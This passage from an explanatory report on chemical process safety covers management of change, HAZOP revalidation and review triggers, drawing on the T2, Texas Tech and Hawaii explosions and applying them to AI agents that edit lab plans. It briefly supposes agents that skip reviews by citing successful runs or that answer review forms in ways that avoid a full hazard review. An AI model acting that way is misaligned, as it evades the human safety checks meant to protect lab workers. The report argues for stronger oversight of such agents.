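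Anyone who had followed the MOC procedure in 1996 would therefore have checked the larger vessel against an analysis that ruled out a runaway, so losing 10% of the cooling surface could have looked acceptable. A good reviewer might still have found the problem in the records of past batches, because in 1991 the operators had written "cooling inadequate to control temp" on one batch sheet. An MOC review should examine earlier runs as well as the approved plan.

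Supervisors told the investigators that they had regarded high temperatures as a quality problem. The batch sheet listed only lower yield and quality as consequences of exceeding 160 °C, which encouraged this view. An agent working to improve yields could make the same mistake if its instructions gave no other reason for the limit.

T2 Laboratories, in Jacksonville, Florida, seems to have had no hazard analysis. The company made a petrol additive by reacting molten sodium with an organic liquid in the solvent diglyme. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), one of the owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor and reported that the temperature never went above 193 °C. After the accident, laboratory tests showed that sodium reacted violently with diglyme above about 199 °C.

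The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, more than 9,000 times as much as the glass one. A vessel of the same shape at that size has about a twentieth as much wall area per litre. The large reactor needed cooling, which the small one had not. A design consultant told T2 that the company needed a HAZOP study as it scaled up, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone did one.

Three of T2's first ten full-scale batches overheated unexpectedly, and one of those became a runaway reaction. T2 used a slightly different recipe each time and never isolated the cause. In July 2005, at batch 42, it increased the batch size by a third. The investigators found no record of any further analysis, although the fire had destroyed documents on the later batches. On 19 December 2007, during batch 175, the cooling failed. The reactor burst with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four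 people and injuring 32.

The Board blames the accident on T2's failure to recognise the runaway hazard, a cooling system with no backup, and a relief system that could not relieve the pressure from a runaway reaction. It does not list the larger batch as a cause. A batch of the original size might also have exploded, so reviewing the increase would not necessarily have prevented the accident.

An MOC review at batch 42 would have had no reviewed process to compare with the new one, so completing the form would only have recorded the larger batch size. The review could have helped if the person responsible had noticed the missing baseline and halted production until T2 had done the HAZOP. The Board thinks a thorough HAZOP would probably have revealed the need for tests on the reaction and the limits of the cooling and relief systems. In an automated laboratory, software could block a plan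 from being processed as a change unless the original plan has a completed hazard review, but it could not check the quality of that review.

### Changes in university laboratories

Two graduate students at Texas Tech University were making a nickel hydrazine perchlorate compound for research on detecting explosives. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, they had been making 50 to 300 milligrams at a time. They decided to make enough for all the tests at once because testing used up the compound and they worried that separate batches might differ. They aimed for about 10 grams, though nobody weighed the product.

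The students had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, and they assumed the same was true of a larger amount. On 7 January 2010, the senior student put about half the product in a mortar, added hexane and broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away. When he came back to stir the mixture once more, the product detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

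The students used the same chemistry as before, but the batch was at least 30 times larger than any they had made. With an explosive, the amount largely determines how bad an accident can be. A safety board for the wider research programme later recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, an amount that can injure a person but not permanently, according to US Navy guidelines. The Texas Tech professors then set a limit of 50 milligrams for their own laboratories.

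They had set a limit of 100 milligrams before the accident, but they had told only some of the students and expected the senior ones to pass it on. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit. A few years earlier, another student had mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive, which a professor immediately divided into smaller amounts. The student who was later hurt had watched this happen, but the group wrote no rule afterwards.

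Even a very simple form of MOC would probably have worked here. A written limit would have triggered the review, and a professor could have refused 10 grams without any new data. No laboratory, department or university policy required the students to ask. An automated laboratory can enforce such a limit in software if it counts the total amount of explosive present as well as the amount in each vial.

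The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no guidelines on how research laboratories should manage changes of this kind. It pointed to the Department of Energy's explosives manual as a possible model. Under the manual, a contractor who wants an exemption from a safety requirement must apply in writing and explain how they will reduce any risk the exemption creates. An experienced engineer reviews the request.

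Researchers at the University of Hawaii were making bioplastics with bacteria that feed on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide. In the established method, the gases came from separate cylinders, mixed briefly on their way to the culture and left through a fume hood. A postdoctoral researcher joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that would waste less gas. *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (Merlic, Ngai and colleagues, 2016) found that the first proposal kept the oxygen on its own line. The team then decided to mix all three gases beforehand in a 50-litre steel tank. From February 2016, the tank stored hydrogen and oxygen together under pressure in explosive proportions.

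At its last filling, the tank held roughly 30 to 40 times as much gas as the laboratory's one-gallon vessel usually did. The tank may have seemed like a small change because the laboratory already mixed the same gases in the smaller vessel. The manufacturer intended the tank for dry air and warned against filling it with flammable gases, but the team assumed the tank was safe because they kept the pressure below its rated limit.

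On 15 March the researcher pressed the on/off button of the small vessel's digital pressure gauge and heard a crack. The dishes inside were singed and broken. She told her supervisor, who advised her not to use that vessel again. The next day she pressed the button on the tank's gauge, which was the same model. The tank exploded, and she lost an arm. The investigators concluded that a static discharge through the gauge had most likely ignited the gas. She had reported electric shocks from both the vessel and the tank weeks earlier.

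The supervisor's advice dealt with the vessel, but the tank had the same kind of gauge and held the same explosive mixture. The advice also didn't include removing the vessel from use, and investigators later found it in the incubator, under pressure and with bacterial cultures inside. After an unexpected ignition, a laboratory should stop every experiment that shares the suspect materials or equipment until someone has explained what happened. Software can find those experiments quickly if the plans record which parts each one uses.

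Of the five accidents, MOC would have had the best chance of finding the hazard in this one, because the relevant facts were easy to obtain. Soon after arriving, the researcher had asked in her meeting notes whether they needed to keep oxygen below the explosive limit, and whether higher levels would be safe to scale up. Merlic and colleagues found no answer. Under an MOC procedure, someone would have had to answer her before anybody filled the tank. Someone would also have had to tell the technician who replaced the tank's leaking seals that it would hold hydrogen. He assumed it would hold only air, and said he would not have worked on it if he had known.

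In their second report on the accident, Merlic and colleagues noted that the university had no formal risk assessment protocols for highly hazardous processes such as this one. A safety inspector had visited in January, when the tank was already in the laboratory, and recorded only documentation problems.

### The 2002 study of reactive incidents

After Morton, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated how common such accidents were. In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (October 2002), it identified 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 were fatal, killing 108 people. Runaway reactions caused about 35% of the 167 incidents.

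More than half of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that neither the PSM standard nor EPA's Risk Management Program covered, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*. The PSM standard also did not cover Morton's dye process or the stage of T2's process that exploded. Synthron's reactor held about 4,500 pounds of material when the accident happened, less than half the threshold for flammable liquids, although the finished batch would have exceeded that threshold.

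*Reactives need tighter regulation, says U.S. Chemical Safety Board*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reported the study's conclusion that regulating by lists of chemicals is inadequate because the hazard also depends on combinations and process conditions. In Morton's process, for example, neither of the two starting materials gave off heat by itself at the normal process temperature.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA amend its Process Safety Management standard to control reactive hazards more fully, according to the Board's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*. By the time of the Board's T2 investigation in 2009, OSHA had done more to raise awareness but had not fully carried out the recommendations.

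In more than 90% of the incidents, the information needed to prevent the accident was already documented and publicly available, according to OSHA's *CSB Study & Report* (2004), a training slide. An AI agent can search a large literature quickly, so requiring it to look for known hazards before every change would take little time and might prevent some accidents.

A literature search would not always reveal a reaction's hazards. When the U.S. Chemical Safety Board looked for published work on T2's process, it found nothing specific to the reaction's reactivity hazards and little apart from patents, which explain how to make a substance but generally leave out the dangers.

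### How strong the evidence from accidents is

The study's totals do not show how many of the incidents followed a change, or how many a review would have prevented. Measuring the benefit of MOC would require comparing the accident rates for reviewed and unreviewed changes, and accident investigations provide neither rate. Chemists often alter reactions without a formal review, and no one investigates the changes that cause no accident. None of the five explosions followed a change that had passed a full MOC review, so they also do not show how often the procedure fails.

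The investigations suggest that even among changes that ended in disaster, most runs did no harm. T2 completed 133 batches at the larger size before the explosion. Morton made six in the larger vessels, and the Hawaii researcher had filled the tank ten times before its final filling. Synthron and Texas Tech, however, had their accidents on the first attempt at the new scale.

These successes were weak evidence of safety. If every run has the same, independent chance of failing, ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. A process that dangerous would complete ten runs without failing about 5% of the time. By the same test, 133 successes are compatible with a failure rate of about 2%. At the three batches a week that T2 was making by the end, that rate would cause an explosion every three or four months on average. An agent should not be able to cite a few successful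 runs as a reason to skip a review.

Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators know which detail mattered, whereas a reviewer in 1996 would have seen Morton's larger vessels as one change among many. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board writes that a review would likely have given Morton another chance to find the hazard, but this is an expert judgement that nobody can test.

All five changes were also made by people, who wanted to avoid running two batches, meet rising demand or waste less gas. An agent with similar goals might propose the same changes, but the accidents give no direct evidence of how often it would do so or how well it would notice trouble. Morton's operators brought several overheating batches back under control by watching the temperature and adjusting the valves. A robot would need suitable sensors and instructions to do the same.

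The three plant accidents are also less comparable to an automated laboratory because they happened in reactors of 1,500 gallons or more, where removing heat is much harder than in a vial. The two university accidents are more comparable. In both, the main danger was the amount of explosive material in one place. Using small equipment does not remove that danger if an agent can order a larger batch or fill a larger container.

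## How is a HAZOP study reopened after a change?

To reopen a HAZOP study, a team goes back to the steps that a change affects, checks whether each earlier answer still holds, and studies anything the first team had no reason to consider. A faster stirring speed may affect two or three rows of the worksheet, while a new reagent can undermine most of them. The law requires plants covered by PSM to keep their hazard analyses current, but most research laboratories can set their own rules for reopening a study.

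### How HAZOP works for a batch reaction

The British chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the 1960s, according to *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre. A HAZOP team first divides the process into sections called nodes. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2013) defines a node as a section where a physical or chemical change occurs, and advises team leaders to make nodes neither too large nor too small.

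In a continuous plant, a node is typically a pipe or a vessel. In a batch reaction, one flask does several jobs in turn, so the team divides the procedure into steps instead. The UK Ministry of Defence says the method applies equally to batch processes in concept, but warns that the data, preparation time and study time differ.

Take a reaction that turns a ketone into an alcohol. The reagent is sodium borohydride, a white powder that supplies hydride, a reactive form of hydrogen. The solvent is methanol, which also reacts slowly with the borohydride and releases hydrogen gas. A vent line carries the gas from the flask into a fume hood. The reviewed plan has six steps:

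1. Dissolve 10 millimoles (mmol) of the ketone in 40 millilitres of methanol in a 100-millilitre flask, and cool it to 5 °C.
2. Add 10 mmol of sodium borohydride, about 0.38 grams, in ten portions over 30 minutes.
3. Stir for an hour.
4. Slowly add dilute acid to destroy the leftover borohydride.
5. Extract the product and evaporate the solvent.
6. Send the remaining liquids to waste.

The team writes down the intention of each step. The intention of step 2 is to reduce the ketone by adding the borohydride slowly enough for the cooling and the vent to keep up with the heat and gas. The team then applies guide words to each aspect of that intention. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, gives flow, temperature, pressure, addition and reaction as examples. The usual guide words are "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "part of" for a missing component and "as well as" for an extra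 one. Teams studying a batch process often add "early", "late", "before" and "after", because doing the right things in the wrong order can be dangerous.

Some combinations make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", and the team skips them. For each of the others, it records what could cause the deviation, what would follow, which safeguards already exist and what action is still necessary. The worksheet for the borohydride reduction might include these rows:

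| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling (step 2) | The chiller fails | Borohydride reacts faster with methanol and releases more hydrogen per minute | A temperature alarm stops further additions | Test the alarm monthly |
| More borohydride in one portion (step 2) | Powder clumps in the dispenser | A surge of gas makes the mixture foam | The balance rejects portions above 0.05 grams | Store the powder dry |
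| No stirring (step 2) | The stirrer bar sticks | Powder settles, then reacts quickly when stirring resumes | A sensor stops further additions | Let only a person restart the stirrer |
| No flow through the vent (step 2) | The line blocks | Pressure rises over several minutes | A pressure sensor stops additions, and a relief valve opens | Check the line before each run |
| Other than borohydride (step 2) | The robot takes the wrong bottle | The reduction fails | A barcode reader compares the bottle with the plan | None |
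| More acid per minute (step 4) | The pump runs too fast | Leftover borohydride releases gas quickly | The pump has a maximum speed | Test the limit with water |
| Borohydride as well as waste (step 6) | The robot added too little acid | Gas builds up in the waste bottle | The bottle has a vented cap | Check that bubbling has stopped |
| No airflow in the hood (all steps) | The fan fails | Hydrogen and methanol vapour collect near the flask | An airflow alarm sounds | Pause the robot when the alarm sounds |

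In a covered plant, the employer must then resolve the team's recommendations promptly, document how it did so, and tell any workers the recommendations affect. A laboratory needs a similar arrangement, because a safeguard listed in the action column doesn't protect anyone until someone implements it.

### Who has to be on the team

Paragraph (e)(4) of the PSM standard, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a study team with expertise in engineering and process operations. The team must include at least one employee with experience and knowledge specific to the process, and one member who knows the study method. One person may meet more than one of these requirements. OSHA also advises that the leader be impartial.

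The international standard for HAZOP has a longer list of roles, which the IChemE Safety Centre gives as a study leader, a recorder, designers, users such as operators, a maintainer, and specialists as necessary. In an automated laboratory, these might be the chemist responsible for the reaction, the technician who runs the robot, whoever maintains its pumps and vents, and a safety specialist to lead. The technician may be the only one who knows that powder clumps in the dispenser in humid weather. A language model could draft rows for the team to examine, but it could not serve as the employee with experience of the process.

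The same people do not have to review every later change. AIChE's *Introduction to Management of Change* describes a review by qualified people who are normally independent of the person proposing the change, often with final approval from someone independent of the reviewers. OSHA's *Management of Change System Guidelines* recommends that each review include someone qualified in hazard analysis. It summarizes a 2008 book from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-funded body within AIChE that publishes widely used guidance on both management of change and hazard analysis.

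When an agent proposes the change, a second copy of the same model is a poor choice of independent reviewer because it probably has the same gaps in its chemical knowledge. The chemist who set the agent's goal knows the reaction well but also wants the result, so a laboratory should have somebody else approve the more hazardous changes.

### Choosing how much to review again

The PSM standard accepts checklists, What-If studies and HAZOP, but it doesn't specify which to use for a change. Sandia National Laboratories' *Management of Change* (2011), a set of training slides based on CCPS guidance, includes a flowchart in which someone decides the level of review before the review begins. That decision is difficult because people know least about the change at that point.

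For the borohydride reduction, a laboratory might choose as follows:

| Proposed change | Suitable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A second powder dispenser of the same model | Checklist | The possible faults are familiar |
| A similar ketone with no other reactive groups | What-If study | The procedure is the same, but the product and waste differ |
| Twice as much borohydride in the same flask | HAZOP of steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 | Gas and heat increase wherever borohydride may be present |
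| A different type of hydride | HAZOP of the whole procedure | The new reagent may behave differently at every step |

A review can also combine methods. AIChE recommends checklists to bring in established engineering practice, HAZOP to review reaction hazards thoroughly, and a What-If study to find concerns the other two may miss.

AIChE's *MOC Hazard Review Level Determination*, an example form, uses two scores to choose the type of review. Five yes/no questions score the degree of hazard, and eight score the significance of the change. Two or more "yes" answers in a set make that score high. If both scores are low, the reviewers discuss the change; if only one is high, they complete a What-If checklist; if both are high, a trained leader conducts a fuller What-If analysis and the team decides whether the change also needs a full PHA.

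The scoring works less well for a reagent swap. One question about significance is whether the change introduces new toxic, flammable or reactive chemicals. A "yes" to this question alone does not give a high score, so a person who saw no other significant effect would choose the middle level of review even for a violently reactive substance. Another question is whether the process "currently" handles incompatible materials in the same equipment. An agent could correctly answer "no" about the old mixture even when its proposal would create the incompatibility. A laboratory that adapts the form should let a new reactive chemical trigger the highest level by itself and make the questions refer to the proposed mixture.

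In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety*, the consultant Jody Olsen argues that a company that used HAZOP for its original study should use it for every change that needs a process hazard review, rather than use weaker methods for smaller changes. Only the size of the review would vary. The team would study the node where the change occurs and any other nodes it affects. For a small change, this might take three people less than an hour or two, plus a similar amount of preparation.

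Olsen accepts that OSHA does not require this. She argues mainly by analogy with dangerous maintenance jobs. A company with a strong safety culture would not relax its welding rules because a job was small, or let the work go ahead on a promise to check within five years whether it had been safe. Some changes are simpler than others, though, and guide words may add little to the review of a familiar one. Her approach has a clear advantage for reagent swaps, because the size of an edit in a plan file is a poor guide to its effect. A short HAZOP would at least make the team restate what the new reagent is supposed to do.

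The team decides which nodes a change affects by tracing its effects upstream and downstream. For a new reagent, it would check storage, weighing and dispensing upstream, and quenching (destroying leftover reagent), extraction, cleaning and waste downstream. It would also check anything the reaction shares with other experiments, such as a vent line or a waste bottle. Software can list the steps that name the new material, but it may miss a step where the material remains as a residue.

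### Replacing sodium borohydride with lithium aluminium hydride

Suppose the ketone also contains an ester group, and the chemist now wants to reduce both. Borohydride generally leaves esters unchanged, so the agent replaces it with lithium aluminium hydride, which reduces them, and changes nothing else in the plan. Mattox, Pham and colleagues (2023) use the same swap to illustrate the danger of substitutions in *Performing Hazard Analyses and Setting Triggers for Reevaluation in Lab-Scale Chemical Reactions*, warning that lithium aluminium hydride may reduce more groups than the chemist intended and cause a violent reaction.

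An experienced chemist would reject this plan in seconds, because lithium aluminium hydride reacts violently with methanol:

LiAlH₄ + 4 CH₃OH → LiAl(OCH₃)₄ + 4 H₂

Each mole of the hydride gives four moles of hydrogen, so 10 mmol gives 40 mmol of gas, or about one litre at room temperature. The flask contains about a mole of methanol, far more than enough to use up the hydride. Most of the hydride would probably react with the solvent before it could reduce anything, so the experiment would fail as well.

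An agent would get no warning from the quantities in the plan. A mole of sodium borohydride weighs 37.8 grams and a mole of lithium aluminium hydride weighs 38.0 grams, so the robot would still dispense about 0.38 grams. As Mattox and colleagues note, borohydride can also release up to four moles of hydrogen per mole when it reacts with water, and its complete reaction with methanol gives the same amount. An agent that compared only the maximum gas volumes would therefore find no difference.

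The two hydrides differ in how fast they release hydrogen. If the borohydride released a litre evenly over an hour, the vent would have to carry about 16 millilitres a minute. If the robot added all the new hydride at once and it released a litre within ten seconds, the vent would have to carry about 6 litres a minute, or 360 times as much. These times are assumptions, and adding the powder in portions would spread out the gas. But even one normal portion of 1 mmol would release about 100 millilitres almost immediately, in a flask with only about 60 millilitres of free space.

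The new hydride also releases more heat. Calculated from standard heats of formation, its reaction with water gives off roughly 500 kilojoules per mole, compared with about 220 for borohydride. The values for methanol will differ somewhat but should be similar in size. The flask would contain 0.25 moles of hydride per litre, and warming a litre of methanol by one degree takes about 2 kilojoules. If no heat escaped, the temperature could rise by about 62 °C with the new hydride and by about 27 °C with the old one. Starting from 5 °C, the new mixture would reach methanol's boiling point of 65 °C. Powder landing on the surface could get much hotter than the mixture as a whole and ignite the hydrogen.

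Going back through the old worksheet gives these results:

| Old row | What still holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| No cooling | The chiller can still fail | The hydride reacts almost at once even when cold, so stopping later additions does little about a portion already in the flask |
| More reagent in one portion | Powder can still clump | The limit of 0.05 grams is no longer safe |
| No stirring | The stirrer bar can still stick | Powder reacts when it touches the methanol, without waiting for the stirrer to restart |
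| No flow through the vent | The line can still block | Pressure may rise within seconds, and the relief valve may be too small |
| Other than borohydride | The robot can still take the wrong bottle | The barcode reader accepts the new hydride because the plan now names it |
| More acid per minute | The pump can still run too fast | The methanol has probably destroyed the hydride already, so the recorded hazard is mostly gone |
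| Hydride as well as waste | The waste bottle still needs a vented cap | The row omits aluminium salts, which can form a thick gel and block tubing |
| No airflow in the hood | The fan can still fail, and the alarm still works | Hydrogen may collect before the robot pauses |

Most of the causes are still valid because the equipment is the same, but the consequences and safeguards no longer hold because they depended on how borohydride behaves. Rows about the equipment alone, such as a hot surface burning somebody's hand, could stay as they were. The number of surviving entries is a poor measure of how valid the study still is, because the safeguards that no longer hold are the ones that kept the hydrogen under control.

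The existing "other than" row doesn't cover the swap. The first team did ask what would happen if something other than borohydride went into the flask, but it pictured a robot picking up the wrong bottle and spoiling a batch. "Other than" prompts people to think of substitutes but doesn't name any, so the team would have recorded the real danger only if somebody had thought of lithium aluminium hydride, perhaps because a bottle of it was on the same shelf. The barcode safeguard was also designed for accidental errors and offers no protection when the plan itself is wrong.

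A better-informed agent would also change the solvent, perhaps to dry tetrahydrofuran, which is compatible with lithium aluminium hydride. This would prevent the violent reaction in step 2 but leave much more hydride in the flask at step 4, when the robot adds aqueous acid. The row about the acid pump, which hardly mattered for the first proposal, would now cover one of the most dangerous steps in the procedure.

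The safe disposal method also changes. Mattox and colleagues' sample safety form gives the instruction "quench with methanol prior to disposal" for sodium borohydride. If an agent copied that instruction for leftover lithium aluminium hydride, the methanol quench could cause a fire.

The team would also need rows that the old worksheet never had. A little water in the methanol makes little difference to borohydride, so the first team had no reason to ask about "more water" in the solvent. With lithium aluminium hydride, that question becomes important, as does "no nitrogen" if the robot handles the powder under an inert gas. Marking the old rows as valid or invalid would not reveal these gaps, so the team has to write new intentions for the steps and apply the guide words again.

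### Changes to a setting and changes to the intention

It helps to distinguish changes in settings from changes in chemistry because HAZOP questions depend on what a step is intended to do. If the agent proposes running the borohydride reaction at 15 °C instead of 5 °C, the old study already includes a question about higher temperature. The reviewers can check whether the consequence and safeguards recorded in that row cover the extra ten degrees. They may need a new measurement, but they already know to measure the gas flow.

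A new type of reaction changes what the step is for. Suppose the agent proposes reducing the ketone with hydrogen gas over a palladium catalyst instead of with borohydride. The old row for "more borohydride" no longer applies, because there is no borohydride to add. The step also has new aspects that the old answers don't cover, such as hydrogen pressure and a used catalyst that can catch fire in air.

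Reaction names do not reliably distinguish these cases. A program that labelled both sodium borohydride and lithium aluminium hydride as "hydride reduction" would miss the difference between them. It is safer to ask whether the original intention, with all its conditions, still holds for the new plan. It does not hold for the first hydride proposal, because the intention included adding the reagent slowly enough for the vent to keep up, and nobody has shown that the new reagent can meet that condition.

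A change of setting is not always minor, because it can start a different reaction. At T2 Laboratories, sodium began to react violently with the solvent above about 199 °C, although nobody had changed the ingredients. An old "more temperature" row in the HAZOP covers a new setting only within the range for which the team had evidence.

A laboratory could build this distinction into its software. Each worksheet row would list the parts of the plan it depends on, such as the reagent, solvent, amount or temperature. When an agent changed one of these, the software would mark the dependent rows as open and hold the plan until a person closed them. A small temperature change might open four rows, while a new reagent would open nearly all of them and require new design intentions. This is a proposal, and it would work only if the first team recorded the dependencies correctly.

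### When to update a study and when to redo it

Under PSM, an employer does not have to update the full hazard analysis after every change. Primatech (2012) explains that OSHA expects the MOC requirements to protect workers until the next scheduled revalidation, a formal check that the analysis still matches the process. The standard requires a revalidation at least every five years, by a team that meets the same requirements as the original team.

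In an interpretation letter quoted by Olsen, *Steps for updating and revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis (PHA)* (1998), OSHA says employers must at least check that modifications went through MOC procedures, or hazard analyses where required, and that the updated analysis reflects them. An agent might alter a reaction hundreds of times in the five years allowed between revalidations, so a laboratory following this approach would need to revalidate after a certain amount of change as well as after a certain time.

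CCPS's *Guidelines for Revalidating a Process Hazard Analysis* (2023) describes two basic approaches. An update keeps the old study and revises it, while a redo starts the analysis again. A team may also combine them, redoing some parts and updating the rest. CCPS bases the choice on three questions:

- Have the requirements for the analysis changed significantly?
- Is the earlier analysis deficient or unacceptable?
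- Have there been too many changes, or has operating experience revealed something significant?

A "yes" to any of these questions is a reason to consider redoing at least part of the study. For Morton's 1995 analysis, the answer to the second question would have been "yes", because the team had dismissed the possibility of a runaway reaction. Adding the larger vessels to that document would have left the mistake in place. *How to effectively revalidate PHAs*, by the consultancy JBF Associates, describes an intermediate option, in which the team corrects the deficiencies in the original study and adds the later changes.

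For the hydride proposal, the team could sensibly keep its analysis of the fume hood and the robot's moving parts, after checking that its assumptions still hold, and redo the analysis of the steps that involve the new reagent, from storage to waste. If the old study were poor or its records incomplete, starting again would probably be quicker than deciding which entries to trust.

People updating a HAZOP study tend to accept what is already in the previous study. *The Most Effective Approach to Updating PHAs* (2020) warns that a session can become "a mind-numbing exercise in blind agreement with the previous PHA". One way to reduce this risk is to have the team write its own answers for the most dangerous steps before it sees the previous ones.

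#### Many small changes

Changes that are acceptable one at a time can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent raises the amount of borohydride by 20% four times, and a reviewer approves each increase as small. The amount has grown from 10 to about 20.7 mmol, and the gas it could release from one litre to about two. If software compares each plan only with the latest approved version, it never reports a change larger than 20%. The software should also compare each plan with the last version that a team studied in full.

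Kenny (2019), in *HAZOP Revalidation and Focus on Major Accident Hazards*, cites a tank explosion that killed one person and injured 36 after several small changes to the tank's design and operation. The paper also describes a less dramatic case from ExxonMobil's site in Fawley, England, where Kenny worked. Eight towers on one unit had alarms to warn of overfilling, and an earlier assessment had rated the risk as low. The records for the worst tower showed that its alarm had gone off 14 times since that assessment. Problems with the steam supply were causing more shutdowns and restarts, and the site was testing the alarm much less often. The team concluded that overfilling had become about ten times as likely and raised the risk for all eight towers to medium.

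The team found this in operating data that a list of approved changes would not have contained. An automated laboratory records far more about each run than a refinery does about each batch of work orders, so it could do the same with little extra effort. More frequent alarms or gradually rising pressure peaks are reasons to reopen a study even if nobody has edited the plan.

In what Kenny calls a Delta HAZOP, the team reviews what has changed since the last study instead of applying every guide word again. He reports that the method typically saves ExxonMobil several team-weeks of work a year at a very large site that conducts HAZOPs often. The first two studies at Fawley produced about half as many comments as a conventional HAZOP would have, but identified more significant risks. Two studies at one company are limited evidence, and Kenny also sponsored the working group that wrote the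 IChemE Safety Centre's guidance on the method.

Chemistry agents could rarely use this shortcut. The IChemE Safety Centre requires at least one earlier high-quality HAZOP based on experience of operating the unit, and recommends redoing the study after significant changes, which may include new chemicals. Kenny wanted two earlier studies, and suggested that a full HAZOP may be more efficient after a major overhaul because it covers interactions between the modifications. A refinery unit that makes the same products for decades can meet these conditions, but a laboratory that changes its reagents every week usually can't. The laboratory might still use the method for a standard reaction that it runs repeatedly.

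The IChemE Safety Centre also rejects copying a study from one "identical" unit to another, because units differ once people install and operate them. Two robots of the same model may have vent lines of different lengths or share waste bottles with different experiments. An agent that moves a reviewed reaction to another robot should therefore not assume that the review still applies.

### The weaknesses of HAZOP

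A HAZOP team can record only the hazards that somebody in the room knows about or thinks to look up. If nobody knows that lithium aluminium hydride reacts violently with methanol, the team won't discover it by applying the guide word "more". Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies* lists chemical reactivity and process changes among the areas where the method has difficulty, and these areas matter most for an agent that swaps reagents. The team can get the missing facts from a table of incompatible chemicals, a literature search and a calorimeter test.

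Primatech also warns that the method's structure can give a "deceptive sense of security". A complete worksheet looks finished even if its answers are wrong. If an agent drafted the worksheet, reviewers would do better to ask for the evidence behind several important rows than to check that every cell is filled in.

Teams usually consider one deviation at a time, but accidents often combine several. In the borohydride reaction, the stirrer might stop while its sensor is faulty, so the robot keeps adding powder to an unstirred flask. Either fault alone might do little harm, but together they could leave a large amount of borohydride at the bottom that reacts when somebody restarts the stirrer.

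Studying every combination of deviations is impractical. A process with six steps, six aspects per step and seven guide words has 252 possible deviations. At five minutes each, the team would need 21 hours to study them, although it would skip many that made no sense. They form 31,626 pairs, which would take more than 2,600 hours at the same pace. Teams therefore have to choose which combinations to study, often those in which a single fault, such as a power cut, disables both the process and its safeguard.

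Even an ordinary study is demanding because it occupies several experienced people at once, and they tire. Olsen estimates that a small change takes a team of three up to six person-hours of meetings in total, before preparation. This is a consultant's judgement rather than a measured average, and it assumes the team already has a sound study to work from. The hydride swap would take longer, since the team would have to rewrite most of the procedure and perhaps wait for a laboratory test.

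## Which changes should trigger a fresh hazard review?

A laboratory should repeat its hazard review whenever a change could make its recorded assessment of heat, gas, toxicity or incompatibility wrong. That includes nearly every new ingredient, as well as changes to the concentration, the order of addition and the way leftover reagent is destroyed. Several institutions have written rules for when to repeat a review, so that the decision is not left to the person who wants the result. These rules largely agree about new ingredients but differ widely about quantities. One university requires a new review after a 25% change, and another after a 200% increase. OSHA's Laboratory Standard sets no such figures, so laboratories choose their own.

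### The Molecular Foundry's form

The US Department of Energy funds the Molecular Foundry, a nanoscience laboratory in Berkeley, California, that assists about 1,000 researchers a year, many of them students. Mattox and colleagues describe a safety form that chemists there have used since 2016. A researcher fills it in before starting a synthesis and goes through it with a supervisor. Formal authorisation comes through a separate database that links each activity to its hazards and training.

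The researcher writes a balanced equation, lists possible side reactions and by-products, and plans the purification and waste disposal. One table gives the amount, hazards and special handling of each chemical. Another covers what could go wrong, how to prevent it and how to respond. The researcher then lists each condition that may vary, with its allowed range. Mattox and colleagues give this example, which includes sodium borohydride, a source of boron in solid-state chemistry:

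| Variable | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Temperature | 150–250 °C |
| Inert gas | Argon or nitrogen |
| Reaction time | 10 minutes to 3 hours |
| Sodium borohydride | 0.5–2.0 grams |

Within these ranges the researcher can work independently. Going to 260 °C or 2.1 grams would require a new hazard assessment and another discussion with the supervisor. The form's triggers include changes to the temperature range, reaction scale, chemicals, equipment size, containment and any cell cultures. Staff often move this section to the top of the form and have researchers complete it last, so nobody overlooks the limits.

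Unlike a rule about percentage changes, a range lets a researcher go from 0.5 to 2.0 grams of borohydride in one step, a fourfold increase, because the review has already covered 2 grams. That amount can release about five litres of hydrogen if it reacts completely with water, so the reviewer has to check the vessel and the vent against the top of the range, even if the first run will use far less.

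The example limits the temperature because borohydride gives off all its hydrogen at 534 °C, and Mattox and colleagues consider 250 °C far enough below that to significantly reduce the risk of overpressure. This assumes the powder is dry, because water also makes borohydride release hydrogen. A laboratory that automates the form should record this assumption beside the limit. Otherwise an agent could switch to a damper grade of another ingredient, keep the temperature at 200 °C and stay within every written range.

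Researchers also have to stop immediately if they see a problem. Any reaction that raises a safety question needs a new assessment, even when every condition is within its range. A chemist might notice a strange colour or unusually vigorous bubbling. A robot needs sensors and numerical limits to detect such signs. It might stop adding reagent when the mixture gets 5 °C warmer than predicted, or when the pressure rises faster than in earlier runs. These limits would still catch fewer warning signs than an experienced person would.

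The Foundry's electron microscopy centre has a stricter version of the form, which requires a new submission for any change in the chemistry or volume of the materials. Its liquid samples are droplets of one to five nanolitres, but researchers may bring up to 100 millilitres of solution, 20 million times the volume of the largest droplet. Automated laboratories have a similar mismatch when a robot dispenses microlitres from a half-litre bottle, so a trigger based only on the amount in each well would miss a hazard in the storage rack.

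Mattox and colleagues report that hundreds of researchers have taken part, but they do not compare accident rates before and after 2016, so the form's effect on accidents is unknown. In an article by Alison Hatt on the Foundry's website, Mattox calls the process "amazingly effective at preventing accidents and injuries", but without figures. She also says that some users object to the time it takes. A laboratory with constantly changing chemistry has run such a system for years, and this finding is better supported than the claim that the system prevents accidents.

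### Thresholds at universities

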